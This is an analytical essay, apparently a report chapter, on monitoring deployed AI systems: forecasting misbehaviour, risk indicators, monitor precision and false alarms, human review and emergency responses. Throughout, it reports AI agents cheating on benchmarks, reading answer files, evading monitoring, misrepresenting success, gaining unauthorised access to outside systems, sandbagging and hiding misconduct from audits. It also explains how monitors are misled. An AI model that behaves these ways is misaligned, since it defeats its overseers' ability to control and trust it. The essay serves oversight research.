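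OpenAI tries to make its tests more like deployment with a method called Deployment Simulation, which starts with recent conversations between users and an existing model. According to The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), software removes the old model's reply from each conversation, has the new model write a replacement, and checks the replacements for bad behaviour. The share of replacements that fail is a forecast of how often users will encounter that behaviour. After release, OpenAI can take the same measurement on real traffic to check the forecast, which is the comparison that public trackers need.

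AlgeriaTech reports that OpenAI replayed 1.3 million conversations and achieved a "directional accuracy" of 92%, against 54% for standard benchmarks. If directional accuracy means correctly forecasting whether a behaviour will become more or less common, the benchmarks did little better than chance. The simulation also exposed a misbehaviour in GPT-5.1, nicknamed "calculator hacking", that traditional tests had missed. The results are impressive, and unusual in that somebody checked the forecasts. But a forecast can be right about the direction of a change and badly wrong about its size, which matters more when a company has to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

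The method also can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. On a service with 100 million messages a day, something just below that limit would happen almost 500 times a day. That rate may be tolerable for rude answers, but not for instructions that help someone build a weapon. A fixed test can check for such rare failures directly by asking for dangerous content thousands of times, but it doesn't measure how often real users ask for it.

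Old conversations also contain only what people did with an old model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that, during limited use inside the company, failed in new ways that tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access, added monitoring of whole trajectories, and later restored limited access. Monitoring real work revealed problems that nobody had thought to test for, but only after the model had started to cause them.

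OpenAI then used the failures to write new tests. It argues that a test should match the tasks and length of real deployments. It found that improving a model's results on these incident-based tests led to safer behaviour in production, which suggests that the tests reflect how the model behaves in real use. This is weaker evidence about other kinds of failure, because the tests cover only problems OpenAI had already seen, and OpenAI made several changes to the model and its safeguards in the same period.

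### Key risk indicators

A key risk indicator is a measured quantity with thresholds, and an organisation commits in advance to particular actions if results cross them. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a developer that uses one to track whether its model gives meaningful help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer sets an "alert threshold" below the level it considers dangerous, so that it has some warning. The model was still under the alert threshold at the time.

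Suppose a company's coding agents complete 20,000 tasks a day, and the company counts how often an agent tries a password that nobody gave it. The normal rate is 2 attempts per 10,000 tasks. If the rate reaches 5 per 10,000, the head of security must review every case within a day, and the agents get no new permissions until the review is over. If it reaches 10 per 10,000, the engineer on call must cut the agents off from shared systems immediately.

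At the normal rate, the company should expect four attempts a day. If attempts are independent, the chance of reaching the lower threshold of ten on a given day is about 0.8%. Daily checks will therefore produce occasional false alarms, as with the tests for a rising error rate, and the head of security will do an unnecessary review about three times a year. If the true rate doubles, the daily chance rises to 28%, and the warning takes three or four days on average. Reducing the threshold would give faster warnings but cause more unnecessary reviews.

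The indicator can also understate the true rate because it counts only detected attempts. If a fault stops the monitor from reading half of the tasks, a true rate of 6 per 10,000 appears as 3, and the company may not start a review when it should. A fault of this kind left about 10% of OpenAI's eligible Codex traffic unmonitored for months. Dividing by the number of tasks the monitor read, instead of the number the agents completed, mostly solves the problem, provided the unread tasks are similar to the rest.

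A more serious mistake is to choose a quantity that isn't closely connected to the risk. Suppose a developer promises to add safeguards once a model passes 40% of a set of hacking tasks. The models that Kouremetis tested passed 41.5% on average, which would be enough to require the safeguards. But 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for published solutions, so the models solved only 26.1% of the tasks. Cheating inflated some models' scores by as much as five times. A model that passes 50% of tasks but solves only 10% would look more dangerous than one that passes 30% without cheating, and a developer worried about hacking skill would restrict the wrong one. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* likewise warns that a model can seem to have a capability when it has only exploited the test.

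Yet the developer shouldn't ignore the cheating after subtracting it from the results. Some of the models read answer files from the systems that ran the test, and that behavior would be a risk in an agent with access to a company's computers. The pass rate combines skill at hacking with willingness to break rules. These call for different responses, so each needs its own indicator.

A cheating indicator also depends on the tool that detects the cheating. Kouremetis cites an earlier audit in which NIST found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a hacking benchmark. NIST cautions that its figures show what its current tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model. The two audits used different runs, and one counted all logs while the other counted only successes, so we can't attribute the whole gap to better detection. But a company that upgrades its detector in June could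 easily see its cheating indicator jump in July even if its agents haven't changed, so it should run the new detector on the old logs before comparing the two months.

Even a well-chosen indicator is of little use unless the developer has committed to act on it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and clear decision-making authority. It recommends that Anthropic replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones and reverse its retreat from earlier commitments to pause. A vague threshold lets the people who would have to stop a profitable product decide whether the threshold has been crossed.

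### Calculating the risk: CENTRY

An indicator shows that something has got worse but usually not why. *CENTRY*, published in November 2026, proposes software that would continually estimate where the risk comes from and adjust the system to reduce it.

CENTRY uses only an AI system's inputs and outputs to infer how much risk comes from the system's data, its model and its hardware (the computing resources available to it). It can't observe these risks directly, so it represents each by hidden variables with an average and a margin of uncertainty. A separate hidden variable tracks rapid fluctuations in ordinary use. Before deployment, people supply an initial estimate of the risk from each source, based for instance on a dataset's documentation.

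The software predicts the next interaction and compares the prediction with what happens. It calculates the "surprise" as −ln(p), where p is the probability it had assigned to that interaction, so an event given a 50% chance scores 0.7 and one given a 1% chance scores 4.6. Many odd requests are harmless, and a harmful answer may be what the software predicted, so a high score does not by itself indicate danger. CENTRY therefore uses every interaction, whatever its score, to revise its estimates about the three sources. It then converts each estimate into a rating between 0 and 1 and compares it with an agreed limit. If a rating exceeds the limit, CENTRY can, for example, remove an unreliable source of documents, reduce computing power or require human approval.

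A simplified version with a single number shows how a belief moves. Suppose the software puts the model's risk at 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the limit is 0.40. A new batch of conversations points to 0.60, but with a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard Bayesian rule weights each figure by one over the square of its standard deviation, which gives the old belief a weight of 100 and the new evidence a weight of 25:

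(100 × 0.30 + 25 × 0.60) / 125 = 0.36.

A second batch like it brings the estimate to 0.40, and a third takes it over the limit, to 0.43, so a single strange batch is not enough to trigger action. CENTRY also allows for changes in the system between updates, which keeps earlier evidence from almost completely outweighing new evidence.

It is much harder to tell the sources apart. If a medical chatbot recommends an outdated dose, its documents may be out of date, or the model may have ignored a correct document. Suppose the software thinks the documents are at fault with a probability of 70%. If the wrong answer is equally likely either way, seeing it leaves the 70% unchanged, and so does seeing it a thousand times. An intervention is more informative. If replacing the documents would stop the errors 90% of the time when the documents are to blame, and 20% of the time when they aren't, then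 a success raises the probability to

0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 91%.

The paper acknowledges that behaviour alone may not identify the source. It proposes training the software on a database of past cases in which experiments, audits or investigations support a particular cause. The method would therefore depend on good incident investigations, which are slow and partly manual.

The paper offers 28 theorems, including a guarantee that all three risks will probably stay within their limits over a chosen period. The guarantee requires accurate estimates of the probability that each risk will exceed its limit. Suppose an operator accepts a 5% chance of any violation over ten steps. Dividing this equally among three sources and ten steps leaves

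0.05 / (3 × 10) = 0.17%

for each. If the estimates may be too low by more than 0.17 percentage points, the guarantee doesn't apply. Checking such small probabilities would take thousands of cases with known outcomes, and the true risks are hidden. That seems a very demanding condition for a chatbot, though perhaps less so for a machine that does one narrow job.

CENTRY comes with a worked example but no experiments on deployed systems, so it has no measured recall or false-positive rate to compare with those of simpler monitors. Its theorems show what would follow if its assumptions held. Other approaches to calculating AI risk are also at an early stage. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a review of five research traditions and a workshop with 22 experts, sets out an agenda of open questions about what rigorous risk modelling should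 look like.

### Risk scores as a product

Companies that sell governance software promise customers a continuously updated picture of risk, but they don't use any of this mathematics. Credo AI's compliance monitoring, for example, is useful for finding unregistered systems and overdue reviews. But compliance is another proxy for risk. A hospital could get an excellent compliance score by completing every required document for a sepsis model that misses most patients with sepsis.

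Combining many measurements into one number can also hide a high risk in one of them. A system with risk ratings of 0.2 for its data, 0.2 for its hardware and 0.8 for its model averages 0.4, the same as a system rated 0.4 on all three. If the limit is 0.5, both pass, even though the first system's model may need to come out of service today. To address this, CENTRY sets a limit for each source as well as for the total, and a buyer should look for something similar in a commercial product.

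A vendor can demonstrate that its dashboard updates every minute without showing that its risk scores are accurate. To show that, it would have to record the scores, wait, and compare them with the incidents that followed. Suppose it scores 200 systems and 20 of them have a serious incident in the following year, 14 among the 100 with the worse scores and 6 among the rest. More than twice as many of the worse-scoring systems had incidents, but with numbers this small the difference could plausibly be due to chance. A convincing test would need several hundred systems, a common definition of an incident, and customers willing to report their failures to the vendor that scored their systems.

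## False alarms, missed cases and human review

When a monitor raises an alarm, someone has to check whether it is real. The share of this work spent on false alarms depends largely on how rare the harm is. If the harm is very rare, even a monitor with good recall and a low false-positive rate can produce almost nothing but false alarms.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations a day and 1,000 of them are harmful. Its monitor reads all of them and has a recall of 78% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the figures that Zhang, Xia and colleagues reported for self-assessment on Claude Fable 5. It flags 780 harmful conversations. It also flags 1% of the 9,999,000 harmless ones, which is 99,990. The precision is

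780 / (780 + 99,990) = 0.8%,

so a reviewer has to read about 129 flagged conversations to find one harmful one.

To get the general formula, let p be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. The share of all conversations that are harmful and flagged is p × r, and the share that are harmless and flagged is (1 − p) × f. Therefore

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f).

When harm is rare, precision is close to p × r / f, so it falls in proportion to the base rate. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) uses the formula to explain why accuracy is misleading for rare events. A program that never flagged anything would classify 99.99% of the conversations in this example correctly.

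The ratio r / f, here 78, is how many times more likely a harmful conversation is to set off the monitor than a harmless one. For half of the alarms to be real, the ratio would have to be about 10,000, which at a recall of 78% requires a false-positive rate of about 0.008%. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies the same reasoning to tools that predict violent crime, and notes that the major studies validating pretrial risk tools typically report a measure like AUROC, which does not depend on the base rate, and rarely report precision. A tool with a good AUROC could therefore still be wrong about most of the people it flags as "high-risk".

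The same monitor has much higher precision where harm is more common. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 8,600 real coding-agent sessions for the research organisation Transluce, found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in around 2% of sessions and misrepresenting their success in another 2% or so. At a base rate of 2%, a monitor with a recall of 78% and a false-positive rate of 1% has a precision of 61%.

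Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude to review. The search found four incidents, all already known to Anthropic, and nothing else as serious. If Claude had wrongly flagged even 0.1% of the transcripts it reviewed, staff would have had 9,200 false alarms to clear.

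### What a false-positive rate refers to

A false-positive rate can refer to a single message, an action or a whole session, and the difference is large. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.4% of an agent's harmless actions and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a session of 200 actions is

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ = 55%.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false-alarm risk as the probability that the monitor raises an alarm at any step of a safe conversation. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) also sets its false-alarm limit for whole sessions, because one false flag can interrupt an otherwise harmless session. A buyer who compares one vendor's 0.4% per action with another's 1% per session could easily choose the product that raises more false alarms, because a session can contain many actions.

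The false-alarm rate also depends on which harmless cases the testers used. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 2.7% on 150 harmless conversations and 6.6% on 76 harmless conversations written to start the way scams do. Because the first figure comes from only 150 conversations, its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.0% to 6.7%. Across 10 million harmless conversations, that would mean 100,000 to 670,000 false alarms.

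Honest failures are often the hardest harmless cases for a monitor of coding agents to recognize, because an agent that tried and failed to repair a program may leave much the same traces as one that cheated. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) found that a more capable monitor is better at telling the two apart, but the study's target allowed false alarms on up to 20% of honest failures. A company whose agents honestly fail 1,000 tasks a day could meet that target and still have 200 false alarms to investigate daily.

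Any monitor can catch more harm by flagging more requests, so two monitors can be compared fairly only at the same false-positive rate. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compared monitors of a model's internal states with the model's own refusals. The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless requests as the model had refused. The monitors did no better than the refusals, which require nothing extra.

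### Adding a second stage

The usual remedy for low precision is to send everything the first monitor flags to a second, more careful one. Suppose the second monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% on the conversations it receives. Of the 780 harmful conversations it keeps 702, and of the 99,990 harmless ones it keeps about 1,000. Precision rises to

702 / (702 + 1,000) = 41%,

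and overall recall falls from 78% to 70%. If a person needs ten minutes for each flagged conversation, the daily workload drops from about 16,800 hours to 284. That seems well worth losing 78 of the harmful cases, at least for harms that aren't catastrophic.

The weak point in this calculation is the second monitor's false-positive rate. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary conversations will wrongly flag a larger share of the harmless ones it receives from the first monitor, because these are the ones that look most like harm, such as a novelist's poisoning scene or a toxicology student's homework. If the second monitor tends to make the same mistakes as the first and wrongly flags 20% of these harmless conversations, 20,000 false alarms remain and precision is only 3.4%.

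Measurements from a real system fall between these two cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage monitor that checks a coding agent's actions before they run. The first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together wrongly flagged 0.4%, so the second stage upheld about 4.7% of the first stage's false alarms. Adding the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, which means it upheld about 89% of the first stage's correct flags. A second stage with these rates would give the provider in the example a precision of 13% instead of 41%.

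Anthropic's figure for missed actions comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed change does not give an agent permission to overwrite the project's history.

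*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tested how much the first stage matters. It compared a setup in which a language model audited everything the agents did with others in which simple rules first selected what the model would see.

| Setup | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs wrongly flagged | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit everything | 81.5% | 11.8% | 47,800 |
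| Gate with untuned rules | 37.0% | 13.2% | 34,000 |
| Gate with tuned rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 14,600 |

The untuned gate lost more than half of the detections and cut token use by less than a third. The tuned gate kept most of the detections, halved the false alarms and cut token use by more than two-thirds. However, the researchers also tuned the auditor's instructions, so better instructions may explain part of the drop in false alarms. If only one run in 10,000 were unsafe, about 0.1% of the runs flagged by even the tuned setup would be unsafe.

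### Why monitors make the same mistakes

Both stages of Anthropic's monitor receive the same input, and only the final instruction differs. This saves computation, but it also means anything misleading in the input can mislead both stages.

An agent's explanation of its own behaviour can mislead a monitor. In the incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but it was attacking real systems. Klain (2026) reports in *Confidently Incorrect* that a monitor that read Claude's reasoning flagged about 1% of its actions, while one that saw only the tool calls and their results flagged about 50%. METR had a similar problem when it used AI agents to investigate the Hugging Face incident. According to Hall and Thompson, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing.

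Anthropic removes the agent's own messages before the auto mode monitor judges an action. The monitor did worse on a set of real dangerous actions when Anthropic left in those messages and the tools' outputs.

This is compatible with the finding that monitors do better when they can read an agent's chain of thought, because the two kinds of evidence concern different failures. An agent that plans to cheat may reveal the plan in its reasoning, whereas an agent that sincerely believes a real company is a simulation will give innocent-sounding reasons. A company could run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it, and investigate when their results differ. That would probably help more than running the same monitor twice.

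Another way to get different mistakes is to use a different model. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a software developer's blog post, describes 51 code changes that Claude had already approved. A second model then reported a serious bug in 29 of them (57%). These are one developer's logs, and another run of Claude might have found some of the same bugs. Still, the rate is high for code that had passed review, which is a good reason to have a second model check at least a sample of what the first one approves.

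### Estimating the missed cases

Staff can estimate how many harmful cases a monitor misses by reviewing a random sample of what it cleared. OpenAI's system does this with 5% of the agent activity that its probes clear.

Suppose that a monitor has found 240 harmful conversations and cleared a million others. Reviewers read 5% of the cleared ones and find 3 more that are harmful. Each of those stands for 20, so the monitor probably missed about 60, and its recall is

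240 / (240 + 60) = 80%.

This estimate is rough because it depends on only 3 harmful conversations found in the sample. Reviewers would find 3 or more only 2.5% of the time if such samples averaged 0.62 harmful cases, and 3 or fewer only 2.5% of the time if they averaged 8.8. Multiplying these limits by 20 gives between 12 and 175 missed cases. The 95% range for recall is then 58% to 95%, so the monitor could be mediocre or excellent. If reviewers checked 20% of the cleared conversations and found 12 harmful ones, the estimate would still be 80%, but the range would narrow to roughly 70% to 89%, and the review would take four times the work.

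If reviewers find no harmful cases in a 5% sample, the monitor could still have missed as many as 60 at the usual 95% confidence level, and its recall could be as low as 80%.

Reviewers will find more missed cases if they sample mostly from conversations that the monitor only just cleared, and they can correct for the uneven sampling afterwards. But they will then read fewer of the conversations that the monitor cleared by a wide margin, which is where a blind spot would be.

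Even rare reviewer mistakes can also badly distort the estimate. The 5% sample contains 50,000 conversations. If reviewers wrongly label one harmless conversation in 10,000 as harmful, they report 5 false misses along with the 3 real ones. This raises the estimate to 160 missed cases and lowers the estimated recall to 60%. A second person should therefore check every apparent miss, which takes little work because there are so few.

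Harm that reviewers fail to recognise is harder to correct for. Suppose they recognise all the harm in flagged conversations, because the alarm makes them look closely, but only half of it in the sample. The monitor has then missed 120 cases, not 60, and its true recall is 67%. If neither the monitor nor the reviewers can recognise a type of harm, such as a dangerous laboratory technique that only a specialist would notice, those cases are never counted, and the estimate stays at 80% however many there are. Reading a larger sample doesn't help, but bringing in a specialist might.

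A sample also can't reveal incidents in records outside the set it was drawn from. Before its search of 481 million transcripts, Anthropic had searched roughly 141,000 and found three of the four incidents. An AI agent had helped choose which transcripts to search, and it missed a set that also had internet access and contained the fourth incident. Anthropic came across that incident in August while gathering transcripts that METR had requested.

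Agents that know about the audits may also try to hide their misconduct. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) use economic theory to conclude that even rare random checks can deter misconduct, because a developer can make the penalty in training as large as it likes. This holds only if the evidence survives attempts to hide it and the agent can't learn in advance which cases the developer will check. They also find that stronger auditing makes the remaining violations better hidden. A drop in the number of violations found in a sample could therefore mean that agents are behaving better or that they are hiding more. Storing the logs where agents can't change them would make better behavior a more likely explanation.

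### Incidents in Microsoft's AI services

The best data on how monitors and people share this work come from Microsoft. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in such services. The researchers took hundreds of thousands of incidents from Microsoft's internal database, covering June 2020 to February 2024. They identified generative AI incidents by the service involved and by words such as "GPT" in the title, and left out incidents that were still open. For comparison, they collected the same number of incidents from other cloud services over the same period.

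| | Generative AI services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Monitors' reports that were false alarms | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| People's reports that were false alarms | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Average time to mitigate (normalised units) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

The 11.0% is the share of alarms that were false, not the share of harmless cases that triggered an alarm, so it corresponds to a precision of 89%. This is far higher than the 0.8% in the example of harmful conversations because service failures are fairly common and easy to measure. For instance, one of Microsoft's monitors raises an alarm when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. Nobody has a similarly simple test for whether a conversation is helping someone build a weapon.

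Part of the gap between the two kinds of service is probably due to how new the AI services were. Almost half of them (45.9%) were still in development or preview. Their monitors were often adapted from tools for other services and were less varied, with 25.9 different monitors per 100 monitor-reported incidents, compared with 74.4 for the other services. The 38.3% figure is not an exact miss rate, because it includes incidents that a monitor would have detected an hour later and leaves out any that nobody noticed.

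Of the incidents that monitors reported, 9.3% had to move to another team, compared with 14.3% of those that people reported. Staff also fixed the monitors' incidents faster, partly because a monitor's report often includes diagnostic data and a link to a troubleshooting guide. But monitors mostly detect problems that engineers have seen before, which are easier to fix however they are found. Incidents in AI services took longer to fix even when monitors reported them, so the longer repair times are not simply a result of people reporting more of the incidents.

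Most of these incidents had little to do with safety. In a subset of severe incidents that the researchers classified by hand, 49.8% were slow or failing services, 35.7% were failed deployments and 14.5% were bad output from a model. Only 3.8% involved a faulty content filter, and that includes filters that blocked harmless requests. The data also end in February 2024, before companies ran coding agents at anything near today's scale. Sidhu and colleagues still relied on the 38.3% figure in July 2026 as evidence of gaps in automated detection, which suggests that nobody has published a better one.

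### Deciding what to review first

Even at a precision of 41%, the provider with two monitors has about 1,700 flagged conversations to review each day. A team of 20 people, spending ten minutes on each conversation, can review 960 a day, so the backlog grows by about 740 a day. After four weeks, the team would need about three weeks to clear it. If they review flags in the order they arrive, a new report of someone planning an attack will wait about that long.

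Triage by severity avoids this. If 10% of the flags are urgent and the team starts with those, it can finish them the same day and spend the rest of its time on the others. It will never catch up with the less serious flags, so it has to decide which to leave unread. In the Microsoft data, too, low-severity incidents took the longest to resolve, because engineers left them until later.

A good ranking combines how likely a flag is to be right with how bad the harm would be. A flag with a 5% chance of being a real case of help with a pathogen should come before one that is almost certainly a real case of spam. Ranking flags by the monitor's confidence alone would reverse that order. But in an overloaded system, giving a harmful case a low severity rating has much the same effect as missing it.

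### Whether people pay attention

Calculations like these assume that a reviewer who reads a harmful case will recognise it. *Alarm fatigue*, the loss of attention that comes from handling many alarms, most of them false, makes this less likely. So does *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what a computer proposes without checking it.

Claude Code used to ask users for permission by default before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. To test whether users read the requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do a coding task in an artificial environment. In each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it was measuring.

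Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's automated monitor blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and did equally well at any point in a session.

The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with alarm fatigue. But about 83% of the testers approved a dangerous command even when they had seen few requests, so fatigue can't be the main reason for the approvals. Automation bias may explain much of the rest. The testers also had less reason to be careful than a developer whose own files are at risk, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that the requests were unnecessary. Careful engineers working on their own systems would surely do better than 13.6%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

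The study also shows that a tired human reviewer adds little to a good monitor. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands the monitor missed. They would have caught about 16 (13.6%) if their mistakes had been independent of the monitor's, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people as well. Together, the monitor and the testers would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the monitor alone.

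People seem to pay attention when they face fewer, more important decisions. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. Many of them may have just preferred a different approach, but they had evidently read the plan.

People sometimes ignore alarms for good reason. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* cites a study by Stevenson that found a pretrial risk tool hardly changed how many defendants judges detained, and suggests that the judges may have sensed how little information a "high-risk" flag gave them. A content reviewer whose queue has a precision of 0.8% can clear everything unread and be right more than 99% of the time, so an ordinary accuracy figure would make that reviewer look excellent.

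An employer can check for this by mixing known harmful cases into the queue, much as Anthropic did with its testers. If reviewers recognise 60% of the planted cases, they probably recognise no more than about 60% of the real ones, since planted cases tend to be clearer. At 60%, reviewers in the two-stage example would recognise 421 of the original 1,000 harmful conversations, a recall of 42% for the whole process. Published figures for a monitor usually leave out the human review step.

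### Whether AI triage relieves reviewers

AI triage reduces how much people have to read. Claude scanned the 133 million contractor exchanges that Anthropic had left unfiltered, and staff then audited the 62 flagged conversations that did not come from red-teaming. No team could have read all 133 million, so the realistic alternative was a small random sample, which would probably have missed any rare misuse.

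The work left for human reviewers can still be heavy. Hall and Thompson tested AI auditors on agent transcripts that METR's human reviewers had labelled. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all cases of reward hacking and about 80% of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. Researchers had told the models to sandbag in most of these cases, so the 80% may not apply to agents that do it unprompted. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a summary of the study, reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so people would spend more than half their time on false alarms. Two of the models they tested, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts at all when given the instructions METR had used.

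Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not good enough where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for measuring how common misbehaviour is. False alarms do less damage to that kind of measurement because researchers can subtract them. If the auditor's recall and false-positive rate are known,

true rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

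Suppose an auditor with a recall of 98% and a false-positive rate of 5% flags 6.9% of transcripts. The true rate of misbehaviour can then be calculated without checking any flags, as (6.9 − 5) / (98 − 5), or about 2%. But if the false-positive rate on these transcripts is really 6%, the true rate is only about 1%. This correction would be useless for misbehaviour as rare as one case in 10,000, because even a tiny error in the false-positive rate could be larger than the true rate.

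Some companies already let AI decide which cases people see. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes how Anthropic's programmers handle the large volume of code that Claude writes. They try to minimize human review time without increasing incidents or reverts (changes they later have to undo). AI agents look for bugs in every change, and other agents vote on the findings. A classifier rates the change's risk to decide how many people, if any, must review it. According to paddo, the number of changes the team accepted more than doubled from June to September, and the share it reverted fell by more than 40%.

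This is encouraging, and it measures results rather than only the accuracy of flags. But twice as many changes with a 40% lower revert rate would mean 20% more reverts in total, so the team may have had at least as many faulty changes to deal with as before. It is also hard to credit the triage system with the lower rate, because Anthropic released better models in the same months. A revert happens only after someone notices a fault, so if fewer people read the code, some faults may take longer to find, and the revert rate would look better than it should until then.

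## Blocking, pausing and rolling back

Once a monitor has raised an alarm, a person or a program still has to stop the harm. Little public work covered this stage for advanced models when *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapted methods from computer security to it. The paper lists restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use a model, limits on its features, bans on particular uses, and shutdown. Developers can combine these, for example by cutting the number of prompts allowed per hour for everyone except pre-approved emergency services.

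### From one output to the whole service

The table runs from narrow responses to broad ones. The speeds are rough, and they assume that the operator has prepared.

| Response | Usual trigger | Speed | Cost when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one output | Classifier | Before the user sees it | One needless refusal |
| End a session | Classifier or fixed rule | Seconds | The user has to start again |
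| Revoke a permission | Fixed rule or administrator | Seconds to minutes | Tasks that need the permission fail |
| Suspend an account | Staff, or software in clear cases | Minutes to days | A customer's own products may stop working |
| Pause an agent | Software or on-call staff | Seconds to an hour | Lost time and half-finished work |
| Limit a feature | Safety or product staff | Hours to days | Every user loses the feature |
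| Roll back a model | Senior engineers | Minutes to a day | Improvements disappear and old faults return |
| Withdraw a service | Executives or a regulator | Minutes, once someone decides | Everyone who depends on it needs a substitute |

Software usually triggers the narrow responses, because a mistake affects only one person briefly, while people usually decide on the broad ones. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown could cause deaths or serious economic damage in some industries. They note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, before many customers depended on either. Withdrawing a model that thousands of companies have built into their products would be much harder.

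A narrow response can also fail to fix the problem. Some cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove onto flooded roads. According to NHTSA, the US regulator for vehicle safety, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated the cars' maps by 20 April 2026 while it developed a proper fix. SFist (2026) reported that in May Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and further problems with flooding.

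### Quarantining an agent

Pausing an agent stops its next command, but the effects of earlier commands can continue. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, describes how an attack can persist in an agent's memory, its working files, the documents it searches, its access tokens and the other agents it communicates with. If staff restart a paused agent with the same memory, they may restart the attack too.

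To quarantine an agent, the operator therefore has to pause it and also revoke its tokens, cut its connections to the network and to other agents, and save its memory and logs for investigators. The survey proposes "Time-to-Contain" as a standard measure, which would let buyers compare products, but its test harness is still conceptual.

OpenAI did something similar on a large scale after the Hugging Face break-in. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused its advanced models on research computers wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. These pauses disrupted research much more than quarantining an agent on the first day would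 have. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" to its research, and many projects were still on hold in mid-August.

### When to act without waiting for a person

Suppose an alarm has a probability p of being true. Acting immediately, instead of waiting for a reviewer, averts harm H if the alarm is true and costs C if it is false. Acting immediately is better on average when

p × H > (1 − p) × C.

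Dividing both sides by p × C gives the ratio that H has to exceed:

H / C > (1 − p) / p.

In the earlier example of a provider screening conversations, the first monitor had a precision of 0.8%, so H would have to be more than about 128 times C. The second monitor raised precision to 41%, which lowered the required ratio to about 1.4. If a wrongful stop costs $50, the harm averted must be worth more than $6,400 after the first monitor and $71 after the second.

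These are averages over all alarms. A monitor's most confident alarms are usually right more often than the others, so an operator can respond to those automatically and send the rest to people, provided the operator has checked how often each group is right.

The best response also depends on p, the probability that the alarm is true. Suppose that blocking an output averts $500 of harm if the alarm is true and costs $5 if it is false, while suspending the account averts $2,000 and costs $1,000. When p is 10%, blocking gains about $46 on average and suspension loses $700. When p is 60%, blocking gains $298 and suspension gains $800. The operator should therefore block outputs on weak evidence but suspend the account only when the evidence is stronger.

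H covers only the harm that would occur while the operator waits, which may be much less than the total. If the harm grows by h an hour, a wrongful stop costs c an hour and the reviewer takes t hours, then H is h × t and C is c × t. The t cancels out, leaving

p × h > (1 − p) × c.

When damage builds up over time, a faster reviewer reduces the stakes but doesn't change which choice is better. But if the damage happens all at once, faster review makes automatic action more attractive because it reduces C, the harm from a wrongful stop, and leaves H, the harm from waiting, unchanged. For example, if an agent is about to publish a password, waiting two minutes for a reviewer can be as bad as waiting two days, but a quick reviewer can lift a wrongful stop after two minutes.

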